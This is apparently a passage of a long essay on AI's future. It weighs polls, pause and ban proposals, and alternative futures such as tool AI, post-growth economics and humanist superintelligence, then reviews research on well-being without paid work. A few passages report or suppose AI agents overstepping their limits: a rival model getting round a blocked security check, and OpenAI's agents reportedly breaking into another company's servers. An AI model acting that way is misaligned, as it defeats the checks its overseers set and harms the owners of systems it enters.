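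The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 percent of the same people wanted developers either to wait for proof that superhuman AI was safe and controllable or never to build it, while 5 percent wanted it as quickly as possible. The 30 percent who said never rejected even AI that had been proved safe. Some may have disliked the world it would create, and others may have doubted that anyone could prove it safe. A pollster could separate these groups by asking people to assume that superintelligence is safe and that everyone has a good income, and then asking whether they want it. None of these surveys included that question.

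The polls therefore support the claim that Americans haven't agreed to the present pace of AI development. They don't show that Americans would refuse the promised life of abundance without work, and they don't cover other countries. One reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever had strong public support. Perhaps none had, but people who distrusted early cars could keep their horses for decades, whereas everyone would have to live with superintelligence as soon as somebody switched it on.

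### Rivals and inspectors

Dean Ball objected to the Statement when it appeared. According to Mowshowitz, he argued that stopping superintelligence everywhere would take a global organisation with essentially unchecked power, and that this would be worse. He added that he would have stayed silent if the signatories had asked for a permanent ban, because he couldn't see how research could proceed under a ban that lasted until someone proved superintelligence safe. Others replied that governments already forbid technologies they consider unsafe, and do so without concentrating power in one body. That is true, but a ban on a dangerous drug can succeed even if some people break it, while a single illegal superintelligence might defeat a ban on superintelligence. That risk is why Yudkowsky and Soares set their limit at so few chips.

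No country wants to stop alone. President Trump has opposed slowing down because China might gain an advantage. Hassabis said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too, and Amodei said something similar in February, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Supporters of a treaty point out that China and the United States have already agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons, though this was easy to promise because neither country had much wish to do otherwise.

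A critic who cares only about purpose depends even more than most supporters of a pause on other countries stopping too. If America halted and China built a superintelligence that worked, Americans would be in something like Klein's story of the red button, and nobody would owe them the rewards. The critic also has less to offer the other side in a negotiation. A Chinese leader has as much reason as an American president to fear a machine that kills everyone, but much less reason to fear one that makes ordinary people unnecessary, which might even suit him because they could no longer go on strike. A treaty would therefore probably have to be based on the fear of extinction, and it might end once countries no longer feared that.

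### What a pause would leave in place

If everyone agreed to a pause and companies stopped training more powerful models today, whether this helped would depend on what critics wanted to keep.

A pause may already be too late to protect many jobs. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, in fields such as architecture and video animation. The best agent's work was at least as good as the professional's on 2.5 percent of the projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic (November 2026) reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent.

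This doesn't mean that AI could take 41 percent of jobs, because a client has to find out which projects it got right, and most jobs include meetings, emergencies or physical work that the index leaves out. But Fable 5.2 would still be available during a pause, and businesses would spend the following years learning to use it. Even Plan A, with its long delay, leaves very little employment.

The ZNetwork essay gives the example of paralegals, of whom the United States has about 400,000. If AI lets each of them do twice as much in an hour, law firms could keep them all and halve their working week, or dismiss 200,000 of them. A strong union or a law on working hours might affect that choice, but a pause on new models would not.

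Some losses unrelated to wages have also begun. The same essay describes an interview with Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, in 2026. He has stopped taking graduate students because he thinks they will have no field to enter within a few years. A pause might leave students more to do than he expects, but it wouldn't restore the problems that machines have already solved.

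A pause would do much more for someone who fears deep redundancy or handover. A great deal of necessary work would still require people, and companies would still need managers who understood what the machines were doing. Today's AI is patient and good at arithmetic, so it may already rival the man with the nine-year-old daughter at explaining fractions, but his father would still need someone in the room to make sure he took the right pills.

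The Sanders and Casar bill might go further than a halt to new training. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could be easily modified to do so. It also includes AI capable of disempowering humanity. The first part of the definition is a far lower bar than exceeding the best humans in practically every field, and a court could well decide that Fable 5.2 has passed it. The new agency would then have to supervise the model's destruction. That would protect more jobs than the Statement would, but it would also take away the AI that researchers could have used during the pause to look for a treatment for Huntington's.

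## Other futures proposed in reply

In the passage of her essay that Hanania quotes, Kelsey Piper asks for a world people would be "actively eager to live in", rather than either the promised future or the present. She complains that futurists describe a world people would be "unhappily resigned to". She argues from their own premise that if AI becomes as powerful as researchers expect, people ought to be able to use it to build something better.

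Some of the people who build AI do sound resigned. Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, told an interviewer that nearly everyone will become permanently unemployable and dependent on welfare. When the interviewer said this would make people angry, Lin agreed that they should be angry with him, but said he lived in a bubble and wouldn't meet them. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) repeats the exchange before turning to a poll of people outside that bubble.

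The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 American adults about the futures that AI companies regard as success. A world without work appealed to 20 percent, while 65 percent opposed it and 15 percent were unsure. Teslo compares that 20 percent with the 23 percent of Americans who told Pew they wanted the United States to take over Greenland. Sixty-eight percent of Blue Rose's respondents wanted humans to make all major decisions, and 58 percent said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing.

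Most earlier polls asked about danger, so this one is better evidence that many Americans dislike the promised future itself. Some of the 65 percent may have been picturing unemployment as it is today, with bills to pay. The poll also suggests that some people want a middle course. Fifty-nine percent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, but only 45 percent wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist. So at least 14 percent rejected living in such a world without saying they wanted no such agents. Some of them were probably undecided, but others may want what Piper wants.

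In his subtitle, Hanania tells such people to stop demanding the impossible. One common demand, to be needed for work that machines do better, is impossible to meet. If a machine can teach fractions better than any parent and is allowed to, no amount of intelligence can make a father necessary for the job. But a twenty-hour working week is possible, and so is a town council with real money to spend. Hanania's point that ordinary people have never had much control doesn't show that they couldn't have more.

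Several people have described better futures in some detail. Four questions help to compare them: what people would do all day, who would decide, what would stop competitors from abandoning the arrangement, and which benefits people would give up.

### Futures with very powerful AI

Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, has sketched a future of shorter working hours, new towns and local government. It comes close to what Piper asks for, because a reader can imagine an ordinary week in it.

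If employment fell from about 60 percent of American adults to 12 percent, the figure in Plan A, and the people who have jobs now shared the remaining work, each would work about eight hours a week, a fifth of the normal amount. The man with the nine-year-old daughter could work on Mondays and be at home the rest of the week. This would suit waiters better than surgeons. A hospital would have to train five surgeons where it now trains one, and each would get a fifth of the practice, so a patient might sensibly prefer the machine. Employers would also rather train one person than five, so hours would probably fall this far only if a law or a strong union required it.

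New towns would help where growth alone can't. If richer people priced the man out of his father's city, the whole family might move to a new town where nobody had yet bid up the land. Local government also suits the decisions a machine is worst placed to make, such as whether to build a swimming pool or a library. But a town whose residents lived on payments from a national government or an AI company would have to worry about what the payer wanted, as councils that depend on grants do now.

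AI could make small communities easier to run. The bloggers Rudolf and Florence imagine AI agents that bargain with one another on people's behalf. One agent could read every job advertisement in the world for a worker while another searched on the employer's behalf, and the two could then settle the details. The bloggers think people would no longer have to fit themselves into standard roles such as "developer" so that large organisations could make sense of them. Agents like these could also help neighbours share a workshop or agree on rules about noise, though people who left all the bargaining to their agents might do very little governing themselves.

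Rudolf and Florence illustrate what people might do with their time by looking at groups that have already escaped scarcity. They mention the salons of the French bourgeoisie, the Victorian upper class (some of whom did serious science), and Burning Man, a festival whose visitors carry food and shelter into the desert and spend a week making art. They admit that such groups also play vicious status games, but reply that people should be free to have their petty dramas. They also concede that a good future would be "shallower, in a sense", because hardship gives people so much of their sense of meaning, but they think the trade is worth it.

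These examples show that leisure can go well, but the Victorian gentleman had servants, and a week at a festival before returning to a job is different from a life of festivals. The salons and country houses also closely resemble Collier's Versailles, so the same kind of evidence supports both the hope and the warning.

In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. He would build it within limits and aim it at particular problems, such as medical diagnosis and clean energy. He rejects an unbounded system with a high degree of autonomy. An AI that could outdo every doctor but do little else would not be a superintelligence in the usual sense. If Suleyman keeps to these limits, his proposal has more in common with plans that avoid superintelligence than its name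 suggests.

Microsoft has put part of this into a draft code of conduct for AI. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it plans a revised version to guide development from 2027.

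Suppose a company asks a Microsoft model to move its accounts to a new system overnight, and a security check blocks it. The model stops, and the staff find the job half done in the morning. A rival's model might get round the check and finish. Some customers would switch to the rival, but a bank would probably prefer the model that stopped, especially after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers in July. Customers could therefore help keep rules like these in place for a while. They are much less likely to do so when the rule is a heavy burden on them and the danger falls on somebody else, and the code binds only Microsoft.

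The code also does little for a nurse who fears that nobody will need her, because her hospital could still replace her with a machine that obeys its owner, stops when told to and never breaks a rule.

### Calls for human agency

Alexandr Wang of Meta hopes that AI will give everyone more agency, which goes further than Suleyman's proposal. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, quoted in Common Dreams, broadly agreed with Wang's post but noted that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so. Fithian proposed an immediate stop to training new frontier models and negotiations with China to make the halt international, so that people could adapt to the technology they already have.

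Agency is also ambiguous, since it can mean control over one's own life or influence over one's country. A universal high income and a brilliant personal assistant would give a woman more control over her life by letting her learn Hindi, travel and start a theatre company, but she might lose any influence over her country. Wang opposes a handover, so he presumably wants her to have both kinds of agency. A company could give her the assistant next month, but nobody has yet designed the institutions that would preserve her influence.

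Dean Ball thinks institutions are what is missing. In the version of his Harvard lecture that OpenAI published, he rejects the common complaint that the technology industry has no positive vision. San Francisco is full of people building flying cars and fusion reactors, he says, but they have no good account of how society would work once the machines arrived. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* reports his attempt at an answer, which he calls "human chauvinism". He believes people should keep control of world events because they built civilisation, and that AI systems may join the conversation but it should remain a human one.

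People who built something have a fairly good reason to keep a say in it. The founders of a village school would rightly resent a stranger who took it over because he was better at running schools. But founders don't usually keep control for ever, and most people now alive inherited civilisation rather than building it. Ball's reason is therefore a stronger objection to a sudden takeover than to a slow one that each generation accepts.

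According to The Harvard Salient, Ball's remedy includes tighter limits on what AI systems can do. It would also give up some "classically liberal" principles by restricting knowledge of AI to a trusted few, and perhaps nationalising the industry. He prefers agreements and incentives to a ban, which might only drive development underground, as happened with the war on drugs. The reviewer objects that this would create a government-backed monopoly, and finds Ball's picture of the good life thin because it consists mainly of people using AI to ask bolder questions and so becoming "a man expanded".

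Ball does have an answer to the problem of stability, because if fewer companies had access to the most powerful AI, fewer competitors could abandon an agreement. But if only a trusted few understood the technology, they would have much of the unchecked power that he feared a worldwide ban would create, and somebody would have to restrain them. The idea of the expanded man also depends on there being something left to ask. If a superintelligence could think of better questions as well as better answers, a person might expand his own mind without adding to anyone else's knowledge.

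### Leaving the destination open

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes "viatopia" (from the Latin *via*, road), a state of society from which people can still reach very good futures, whichever those turn out to be. Such a society would have a low risk of destroying itself, let people with different moral views flourish and argue, and avoid irreversible decisions. MacAskill doesn't try to say what people should do all day.

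Lederman, Zhou and Bostrom value such different things that any detailed utopia would disappoint somebody, so it makes sense not to choose a final destination. A planner who is sure what people need can do terrible harm to those who need something else. In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, published by Google DeepMind's new institute, Stephen Cave (2026) calls for visions of utopia as well as plans for averting disaster. But he takes the turmoil of the twentieth century as a warning and asks for a "pragmatic utopianism" of humility and hope.

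Klein's red button would fail MacAskill's test, while a four-year term for an AI president might pass. But a society can also lose choices without deciding anything. Human doctors' skills could die out while philosophers debate whether to keep them, and preserving those skills during the debate would mean sending some patients to human doctors who are worse than AI.

Viatopia also needs somebody to enforce it. If one company or country could settle the future by itself, an agreement to wait would last only as long as that company or country was willing to wait. An authority strong enough to stop it might also be strong enough to impose its own plan. Several powers that could each block the others would be safer, but they would have to stay roughly equal while the technology changed very fast.

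### Futures without superintelligence

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes giving up superintelligence and building what he calls tool AI instead. Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which launched the Statement. He reads the letters AGI, which usually stand for artificial general intelligence, as autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system with all three at or above the level of the best people could replace them wholesale, while tool AI lacks at least one. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins far better than any chemist, but it lacks generality because it can't do anything else. A chatbot may answer questions on almost any subject but lack autonomy because it does nothing until somebody asks.

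His plan has four parts:

1. Governments would require developers to measure and report how much computing power they use to train and run large AI systems.
2. Governments would set hard caps on that power, for training so that systems don't become too capable, and for operation so that they don't run too fast for people to follow.
3. Developers who combined high autonomy, generality and intelligence would be liable for any harm, whether or not they had been careless, while makers of more limited systems would get legal protection.
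4. The most dangerous systems would need strong guarantees of safety and control before anyone built them, and ordinary tools would face lighter rules.

Only a few companies make the specialised chips, so governments could enforce the caps through those companies. These companies could also build the limits into the hardware, as phone makers do with security features.

People in Aguirre's future would still go to work, since the tools would make experts more effective without replacing them. The nurse would have better instruments, and her patients would still need her. He expects tools to be highly disruptive and doesn't promise that everyone would keep their job, so he also wants new ways to spread the gains. He thinks AI tools could transform medicine and science and provide the benefits of superintelligence without anyone building it. AlphaFold partly supports his view. But nobody knows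 whether a tool could find a cure for Huntington's disease as quickly as a superintelligence could, and the man who has the disease would lose most if Aguirre were wrong.

A second difficulty is that autonomy may no longer lag behind the other abilities, as Aguirre wrote that it did in March 2025. The July break-in by OpenAI's agents and Fable 5.2's freelance work suggest that it has been catching up. Companies could argue that neither system crosses his line, because neither matches top people at everything. A regulator who thought they were close to it would have to take away tools that many people already use, which is harder than banning a system that nobody has built yet.

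The caps on computing power would also have to keep falling. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) report in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that the smallest model able to solve a given difficult problem has been halving in size every three months. If that continued for two years, a model 256 times smaller could do the same work. The computing power needed may not fall as fast as model size, but a fixed cap would still allow more capable systems every year. Lowering the cap would take computing power away from firms and hospitals that had come to depend on it.

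O'Neill and colleagues base their own proposal on post-growth economics. Post-growth economists think rich countries should stop pursuing growth for its own sake and aim for enough for everyone within the planet's limits. They argue that AI built inside an economy devoted to endless growth will serve that growth. Even an AI that did exactly what its makers intended would do so if they intended to sell more.

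O'Neill and colleagues would replace optimising with satisficing, which means stopping once a result is good enough. A delivery firm's optimising AI would keep cutting minutes from drivers' rounds indefinitely, whereas a satisficing one would stop once the parcels arrived by evening. They want communities to treat AI as a commons, something its users own and manage together. They also favour tools that increase people's own abilities over agents that act alone. They would cap resource use so that cheaper production doesn't simply lead to more production.

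If AI did cause mass unemployment, O'Neill and colleagues think governments would need redistributive policies such as a wealth tax and a universal basic income. Some post-growth economists prefer a job guarantee, in which the government offers paid work, such as caring for old people, repairing houses and restoring rivers, to anyone who wants it. A basic income leaves people to find their own use for their time, whereas a guaranteed job gives them somewhere to go, colleagues and a chance of being thanked, as well as money.

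Those advantages depend on the work being useful. If a machine could restore the river in an hour, a crew that spent the summer on it would be like the doctor whose patient waits so that the doctor can feel useful. With tool AI, however, people would still have plenty to do for one another. The guarantee therefore fits a world without superintelligence much better than one with it, where it would be hard to defend as a way of saving purpose.

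### How much would people lose?

The post-growth case rests partly on the claim that extra income does little for people whose needs are already met. Rudolf and Florence dispute this with data from 142 countries, where life satisfaction correlates with income per person (0.79) and energy use (0.74). No country in their data combines high satisfaction with low income.

The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because the correlation uses a logarithmic scale. Satisfaction rises by the same amount each time income doubles, so an extra $1,000 raises a poor family's satisfaction far more than a rich one's. If the pattern held at incomes higher than anyone has yet had, a society that chose a hundredfold rise in output over a thousandfold rise would have 90 percent less output but lose only a third of the gain in satisfaction. A tenfold rise would still bring a third of the gain. The pattern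 might not hold at such high incomes, and a comparison between countries can't prove that income causes the satisfaction. Even so, it suggests that people could give up a great deal of growth for work or self-government and still get most of the satisfaction that growth would bring.

The benefits of medical progress rise less smoothly than those of income. Research that gets a tenth of the way to a cure for Huntington's disease may do nothing for someone who has it. So the proposals without superintelligence would probably do more harm by delaying discoveries than by reducing incomes.

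The table sets out the answers that each proposal offers or implies.

| Proposal | What people do all day | Who decides | What stops competitors from leaving | What people give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krier's new towns | Short paid work and local politics | Mostly local governments | National laws on hours, but nothing abroad | Some output |
| Humanist superintelligence | Whatever work its owners leave to people | People, who can shut it down | Customers' preference for obedient AI | Some speed and autonomy |
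| Wang's greater agency | Left open | People, by means he leaves open | A change of course by the whole industry | Left open |
| Ball's human primacy | Ask bolder questions with AI's help | People, with a trusted few controlling the technology | Restricted access | Open research and some liberal principles |
| Viatopia | Left open for later | Many groups, none permanently | A balance of power or a strong authority | Gains that need an irreversible choice |
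| Aguirre's tool AI | Jobs with better tools | People and their institutions | Chip controls, liability and later treaties | Discoveries that tools can't make |
| Post-growth with a job guarantee | Guaranteed work and free time | The public, with AI as a commons | Public wages at home, agreements abroad | Much of the growth in rich countries |

### Which arrangements could last

The fourth column is for each proposal's answer to Zvi Mowshowitz's claim that if anyone builds superintelligence, the alternatives to handover are worse or unstable.

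Wang's hope and Microsoft's code would both work if every developer behaved well, but neither does much to answer the charge that those who don't will win. A promise by one company can still be useful, since it gives governments a standard they could later impose on the others. Until they do, Microsoft risks losing ground whenever a rival releases a model without the same restraint.

The case for Krier's towns is stronger than one might expect, because competition doesn't make every kind of inefficiency unsustainable. Suppose a country that keeps people in its councils, hospitals and factories grows at 20 percent a year, while a rival that has handed everything to machines grows at 25 percent. After 20 years, the first country would be 38 times as rich as at the start, and few of its people would feel poor. But if the two economies began equal, the first would now be only 44 percent as large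 as the rival's, and the gap would keep widening. Whether the arrangement lasted would then depend on whether the rival threatened it, so keeping human teachers and librarians would be much safer than keeping human generals.

Elon Musk favours amplifying the human brain with machine computation as another way of keeping up. If it worked, employers would have less to gain by replacing people. But they would then prefer people with implants, so workers who wanted to keep their jobs might have no real choice about getting one. The biological part of the mind could also become the slow part, and the pressure to leave it out would return.

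MacAskill and Ball both take stability seriously. MacAskill makes it his aim, but people would have to build and maintain a balance of power, and he can't assume they will. Ball's restricted access is easier to picture, and it would protect human primacy for as long as the trusted few wanted it to, but it does little for people outside that group.

Aguirre gives the fullest answer. Under his plan, no one would have to resist using a superintelligence, because none would exist, and he identifies the companies through which governments could enforce the limit. Rivals would still be tempted to cheat, and he accepts that lasting control would need international agreements like those on nuclear weapons. His plan also shows that a critic can oppose superintelligence and still propose a better future, since that future may be one without it. The argument against gentler versions leaves this out.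 Telling such a critic that no stable middle exists gives her a reason to support Aguirre, and she can do so without giving up on medicine or abundance.

Aguirre says humanity might eventually choose to build more independent systems that are less like tools and more like "wise and powerful benefactors", once people understand them well enough and can govern them. He wants humanity as a whole to make that decision deliberately. Zhou would presumably oppose building such systems. In the meantime, the man with Huntington's disease would have to rely on the tools for a cure.

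## How people fare without paid work

Sixty-seven percent of Americans say that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity, according to a December 2025 poll in which Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 people to imagine robots and AI doing almost all paid work. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure at the start of its review of research on people who live without paid work. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, which published the results, adds that young people were keener than most on being free to pursue their own interests, but that fewer than 30 percent even of them thought it would be a good thing.

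Hardly anyone who answered that poll has lived in such a world. But many people already live without a job, and for almost a century researchers have studied how they fare. Chan and her co-authors, all at Google DeepMind, compare the unemployed, the retired, lottery winners and several other groups.

These studies measure life satisfaction, daily mood and sense of purpose, which can change independently. Life satisfaction is how a person rates her life as a whole, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. Daily mood is how she feels from hour to hour. A sense of purpose is the feeling that her life has a direction and a point. The mother of a newborn, for example, can be tired and tearful all week without doubting her purpose. Purpose is the main concern of critics of a future without work, but researchers have measured it less than the other two.

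### Losing a job

Unemployed people are worse off on average than people with jobs. In 2009 the psychologists Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser combined 324 studies and found psychological problems in 34 percent of unemployed people, against 16 percent of people in work. Part of that gap could exist because depressed people lose their jobs more often, so researchers also study factory closures, which put everyone out of work regardless of their mental health.

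According to Chan and colleagues, plant closures harm people too, and unemployment does more harm the longer it lasts. In Denmark, which has generous benefits, people who lost their jobs in a plant closure had a 79 percent higher risk of dying that year, and their risk was still 11 percent higher twenty years later. Few people of working age die in any one year, so the 79 percent increase probably means only a few extra deaths per thousand workers.

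Unemployment lowers people's daily mood much less than their satisfaction with life. The economist Andreas Knabe and colleagues asked employed and unemployed Germans how they had felt during each activity of the previous day. The unemployed were much less satisfied with their lives, but their days were about as pleasant on average. They enjoyed similar activities less than people with jobs did, but had more time for the enjoyable ones. For example, a man who rates eight hours at work at 5 out of 10 and his other eight waking hours at 7 would average 6. An unemployed man who spends one hour on job applications, rated at 3, and fifteen hours on things he rates at 6.2 would also average 6.

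This helps defenders of a future without work against anyone who expects people to be miserable in it, but not much against Lederman, who thinks people could be content and still have lost something.

The best-known study of what the unemployed lose began in 1931 in Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied its 478 families. In about three-quarters of them, nobody had a job. The villagers had more time to read and the library had stopped charging fees, yet they borrowed only about half as many books as before. The men walked slowly and kept stopping in the street. When the researchers asked them to write down how they spent the day, they could remember little besides getting up, eating and going to bed.

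Jahoda later argued that a job supplies five things besides pay: a timetable, contact with other people, status and identity, regular activity, and a share in some purpose larger than one's own. Employers don't create jobs to provide these benefits, but people suffer when they lose them. The psychologist David Fryer replied in 1986 that most of the harm comes from lack of money, because it prevents people from planning their lives. There is some support for his view in Marienthal, where the families who kept their spirits up had almost twice as much money per head as those who had become apathetic.

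An Australian study that tested the two accounts against each other found some support for both. Financial strain best predicted distress among unemployed people, but a lack of status, a timetable and shared purpose also mattered. Social contact and regular activity made no clear difference. A universal high income would relieve the financial strain but not the other problems. A choir or a football club could provide a timetable and a shared purpose, and perhaps some status, but only if someone organised it and people attended.

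The researchers noticed that the women of Marienthal were unpaid rather than unemployed, because running their households still filled their days. Some of them wanted to return to the factory anyway, which suggests that being needed at home may not be enough to replace a job. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) quotes one woman who said that going back would be the happiest day of her life, and not only because of the money. She said she hardly felt alive shut up alone at home.

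### The shame of not working

Unemployed people today live among people who have jobs and who may think less of them for not having one, which can make them less satisfied with their lives. In a German study, unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they reached pension age and officially became retired, although their income and daily routine barely changed. A wider European study found that depression fell by 23 percent when people passed the age at which they could retire early, although they received no significant increase in benefits and didn't socialise more.

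This may be the best evidence the defenders have. The same person, with similar days and much the same income, felt better once nobody expected him to work. If machines did all the jobs, nobody would expect anyone to work. British research points the same way, since unemployment hurts people less when their partner is also out of work, or when many others of their sex in the region are.

There are two reasons for caution. Neighbours may respect a pensioner because they think she has earned her rest, but a woman of 25 who had never worked couldn't claim that. Being unemployed alongside many others also doesn't always protect people. Chan and colleagues mention that job loss raises the risk of death more where local unemployment is high. In Marienthal, nearly everyone was out of work, and many still became apathetic. But the villagers were very poor, so we can't tell from their experience how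 people would fare in a rich town without jobs.

### Choosing to stop

Bostrom compared life without work to a comfortable retirement, and retirees seem to be doing well. More than 90 percent of American retirees say they are satisfied with their lives. Americans over 60 rate their satisfaction at 7 or 8 out of 10, about the national average, despite worse health and lower incomes. One study that followed people through retirement found that well-being hardly changed for about 70 percent, dipped and recovered for 25 percent, and steadily improved for 5 percent. It found no group with a lasting decline. But it included only people who lived at least about eight years after retiring, so it may have missed some of those who fared worst.

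Purpose holds up slightly less well. Studies find that it drops a little on average after retirement, though people who leave physically hard jobs in which they had little say often gain a sense of purpose. Retirement also seems to harm memory. Comparisons between countries that encourage people to retire at different ages indicate that stopping early causes a significant decline in mental ability.

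These averages hide a large difference between people who chose to retire and the 20 to 30 percent who say that illness, an employer or family duties forced them to. Those forced to retire do worse, even when researchers allow for health and income, and fare more like the unemployed. Mothers show the same pattern. In one American study, those who stayed at home but wanted a job were the worst off, even compared with those who had to work for the money but would rather have been at home.

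Chan and colleagues conclude that having a choice matters more than having a job. This suggests that people would fare better in a post-work world they entered gradually and willingly than in one that arrived through mass dismissals. An insurance company that offered its staff early retirement on full pay, for example, would probably do them less harm than one that dismissed them all with the same money. But even the first company would eventually have no jobs left for staff who declined the offer.

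What retired people do with their time also makes a difference. Volunteers are healthier and more satisfied than people who don't volunteer, and have a stronger sense of purpose, though part of the difference may be that healthier people are more likely to volunteer. Some studies find benefits from one hour a week and little further gain after two. Grandparents who occasionally look after children tend to be in better mental health, but those who become the main carers are often worse off, especially grandfathers. So being needed seems to do people good in moderate amounts, and a world without jobs could easily provide an hour or two of it a week, as long as people still had to do some things for one another.

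Retired people have a working life to look back on, though, and most have perhaps twenty years left to fill. Someone born into a post-work world would have sixty or more years of adulthood without a job, or many centuries if Bostrom is right about medicine. Research on young people without work is less encouraging. Unemployment can lower life satisfaction for years after a person finds another job, and this effect may be worst for those who were unemployed early in life. Again, these young people wanted a job while their friends had one.

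### Money without the work

Chance decides which lottery players win, so winners and losers should otherwise be alike. Researchers can therefore compare them to study how people fare with income they didn't earn. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) surveyed 3,362 Swedish players 5 to 22 years after a draw and compared people who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts.

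Each $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 of a point on the survey's 0 to 10 scale. The effect was small, but it showed no sign of wearing off. Most of it seems to have come from winners being more satisfied with their finances. Happiness and mental health improved by less than half as much, too little to distinguish from no change. The study did not measure purpose. It counts against the popular belief that sudden wealth ruins people, since the winners spent their money slowly and were still a little more satisfied many years later.

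Most winners also kept their jobs. Furaker and Hedenus (2009) found in *Gambling Windfall Decisions* that fewer than 12 percent of Swedish winners quit. About 24 percent took a period of unpaid leave, 16 percent cut their hours and 62 percent did none of these. The average prize was a little under $400,000 in today's money, or about $13,000 a year if spread over thirty years, so many winners couldn't have afforded to stop working. One study of American winners is a better test because they had won $7.2 million on average. The large majority kept working, and those who did had won an average of $5.2 million.

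A critic can fairly say that these people got something from their jobs that money couldn't buy. They were more likely to stay if the job was rewarding or central to their identity. But they could choose which parts of work to keep. Someone with $5 million can refuse night shifts, take August off and leave a bad manager. Their experience therefore supports the case for a world in which nobody needs a job but good jobs still exist. It doesn't show how the same people would have fared if their employers no longer needed them.

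Chan and colleagues leave out trials of basic income because most people in them continue to work. In one of the largest American trials, OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Sam Altman helped to fund, gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years. Another 2,000 received $50 a month. Those who received the larger payment worked only one to two hours a week less than the others and spent most of the extra time on leisure. They reported less stress and mental distress in the first year, but the improvement had disappeared by the second.

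That result is disappointing for anyone who hopes money alone will keep people in good spirits. But $1,000 a month isn't enough to live on, and recipients knew the payments would end. Payments tested in poorer countries have also had modest effects. Hussam and colleagues cite an analysis finding that payments that doubled what people could consume improved mental health by about 0.12 standard deviations.

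### The same money, with and without a job

None of these studies separates work from pay, because people who lose a job lose both and lottery winners can have both. Hussam and colleagues separated the two in an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees who had fled massacres in Myanmar for Bangladesh. Bangladesh doesn't allow the refugees to work, and those in the study spent about eight hours of a typical day napping or sitting idle.

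The researchers randomly divided them into three groups for eight weeks. The first group had a job walking around their part of the camp four times a day and recording what their neighbours were doing, for about three days a week and two and a half hours a day. The second group received the same money just for answering a weekly survey, and the third answered the survey for a small fee.

On an index that combined depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth and similar measures, the workers gained 0.21 compared with the third group. The cash group gained 0.06, which could have been due to chance. The workers were also ten percentage points less likely to be depressed and did better on tests of memory and arithmetic, although the job required neither. Some of the benefits lasted at least six weeks after the job ended.

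The exception was life satisfaction, which rose in both groups. Among the refugees, those with jobs had the advantage in mood and self-worth, whereas unemployed Germans had ordinary moods but low life satisfaction. The refugees and the Germans differed in too many ways for the contrast to show much, but it is a good reason not to equate any one measure with well-being.

After the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers one more week at various wages. About 70 percent were willing to work it for nothing. More than half still preferred the unpaid week over $2.50 for answering a short survey, which was about as much as the average participant had in savings.

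This is the strongest evidence that a job can be worth having apart from the pay, and it supports the critics against those who think income alone is enough. It also supports the case for a job guarantee, because the researchers had invented the job and it took less than eight hours a week. If everyone now employed shared the jobs that Plan A leaves, each person would work about that much.

The experiment gives less support to the idea that people need to serve others. It found little evidence that workers benefited from the company, the fixed schedule or the job's usefulness to the community. It also made little difference whether they had been especially idle or bored before. The clearest effect was on how valuable people felt to their own families, and almost all of it came from men. The job raised men's view of their standing at home, while the cash, if anything, lowered it. Women's view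 of their standing rose with either the job or the cash.

Men in that community are supposed to earn the family's living, so the cash may have reminded them that they weren't doing so. The German evidence on retirement suggests that such a norm could fade if no man anywhere earned a living. But that could take a generation or two, and the men who lost their jobs first would suffer most.

### What workers say they would do

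Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, found that some people without interesting jobs would also miss work for its own sake. In June and July 2026, he surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. He asked them to rate how much various features of a job mattered to them, and classified them by the features they rated highest.

A third valued their job mainly for its own sake, while 26 percent cared most about pay and benefits, 23 percent about belonging and company, and 17 percent about status. Lederman's dread may be unusual, but the attachment behind it was about as common among people on low incomes (32 percent) as among those on middle (33 percent) and high incomes (34 percent). It differed more by occupation, at 38 percent for professionals and 31 percent for service and sales workers.

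The one-third figure depends somewhat on how Jacobs sorted people. He left out workers who rated everything equally or cared strongly about nothing, and including them would lower the figure to 29 percent. About 2,000 of the 6,224 people he classified had tied scores, and he put them in whichever category was rarer at that score. The Indian respondents came from an online survey and were mostly graduates.

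What "for its own sake" covers matters more for the dispute over purpose. Jacobs combined three features under that phrase: a sense of purpose, the chance to learn, and contributing to society. In a post-instrumental world, a chemist could keep learning chemistry and might find a purpose in it, but she couldn't contribute to society by making discoveries. The survey doesn't show which of the three she would miss most.

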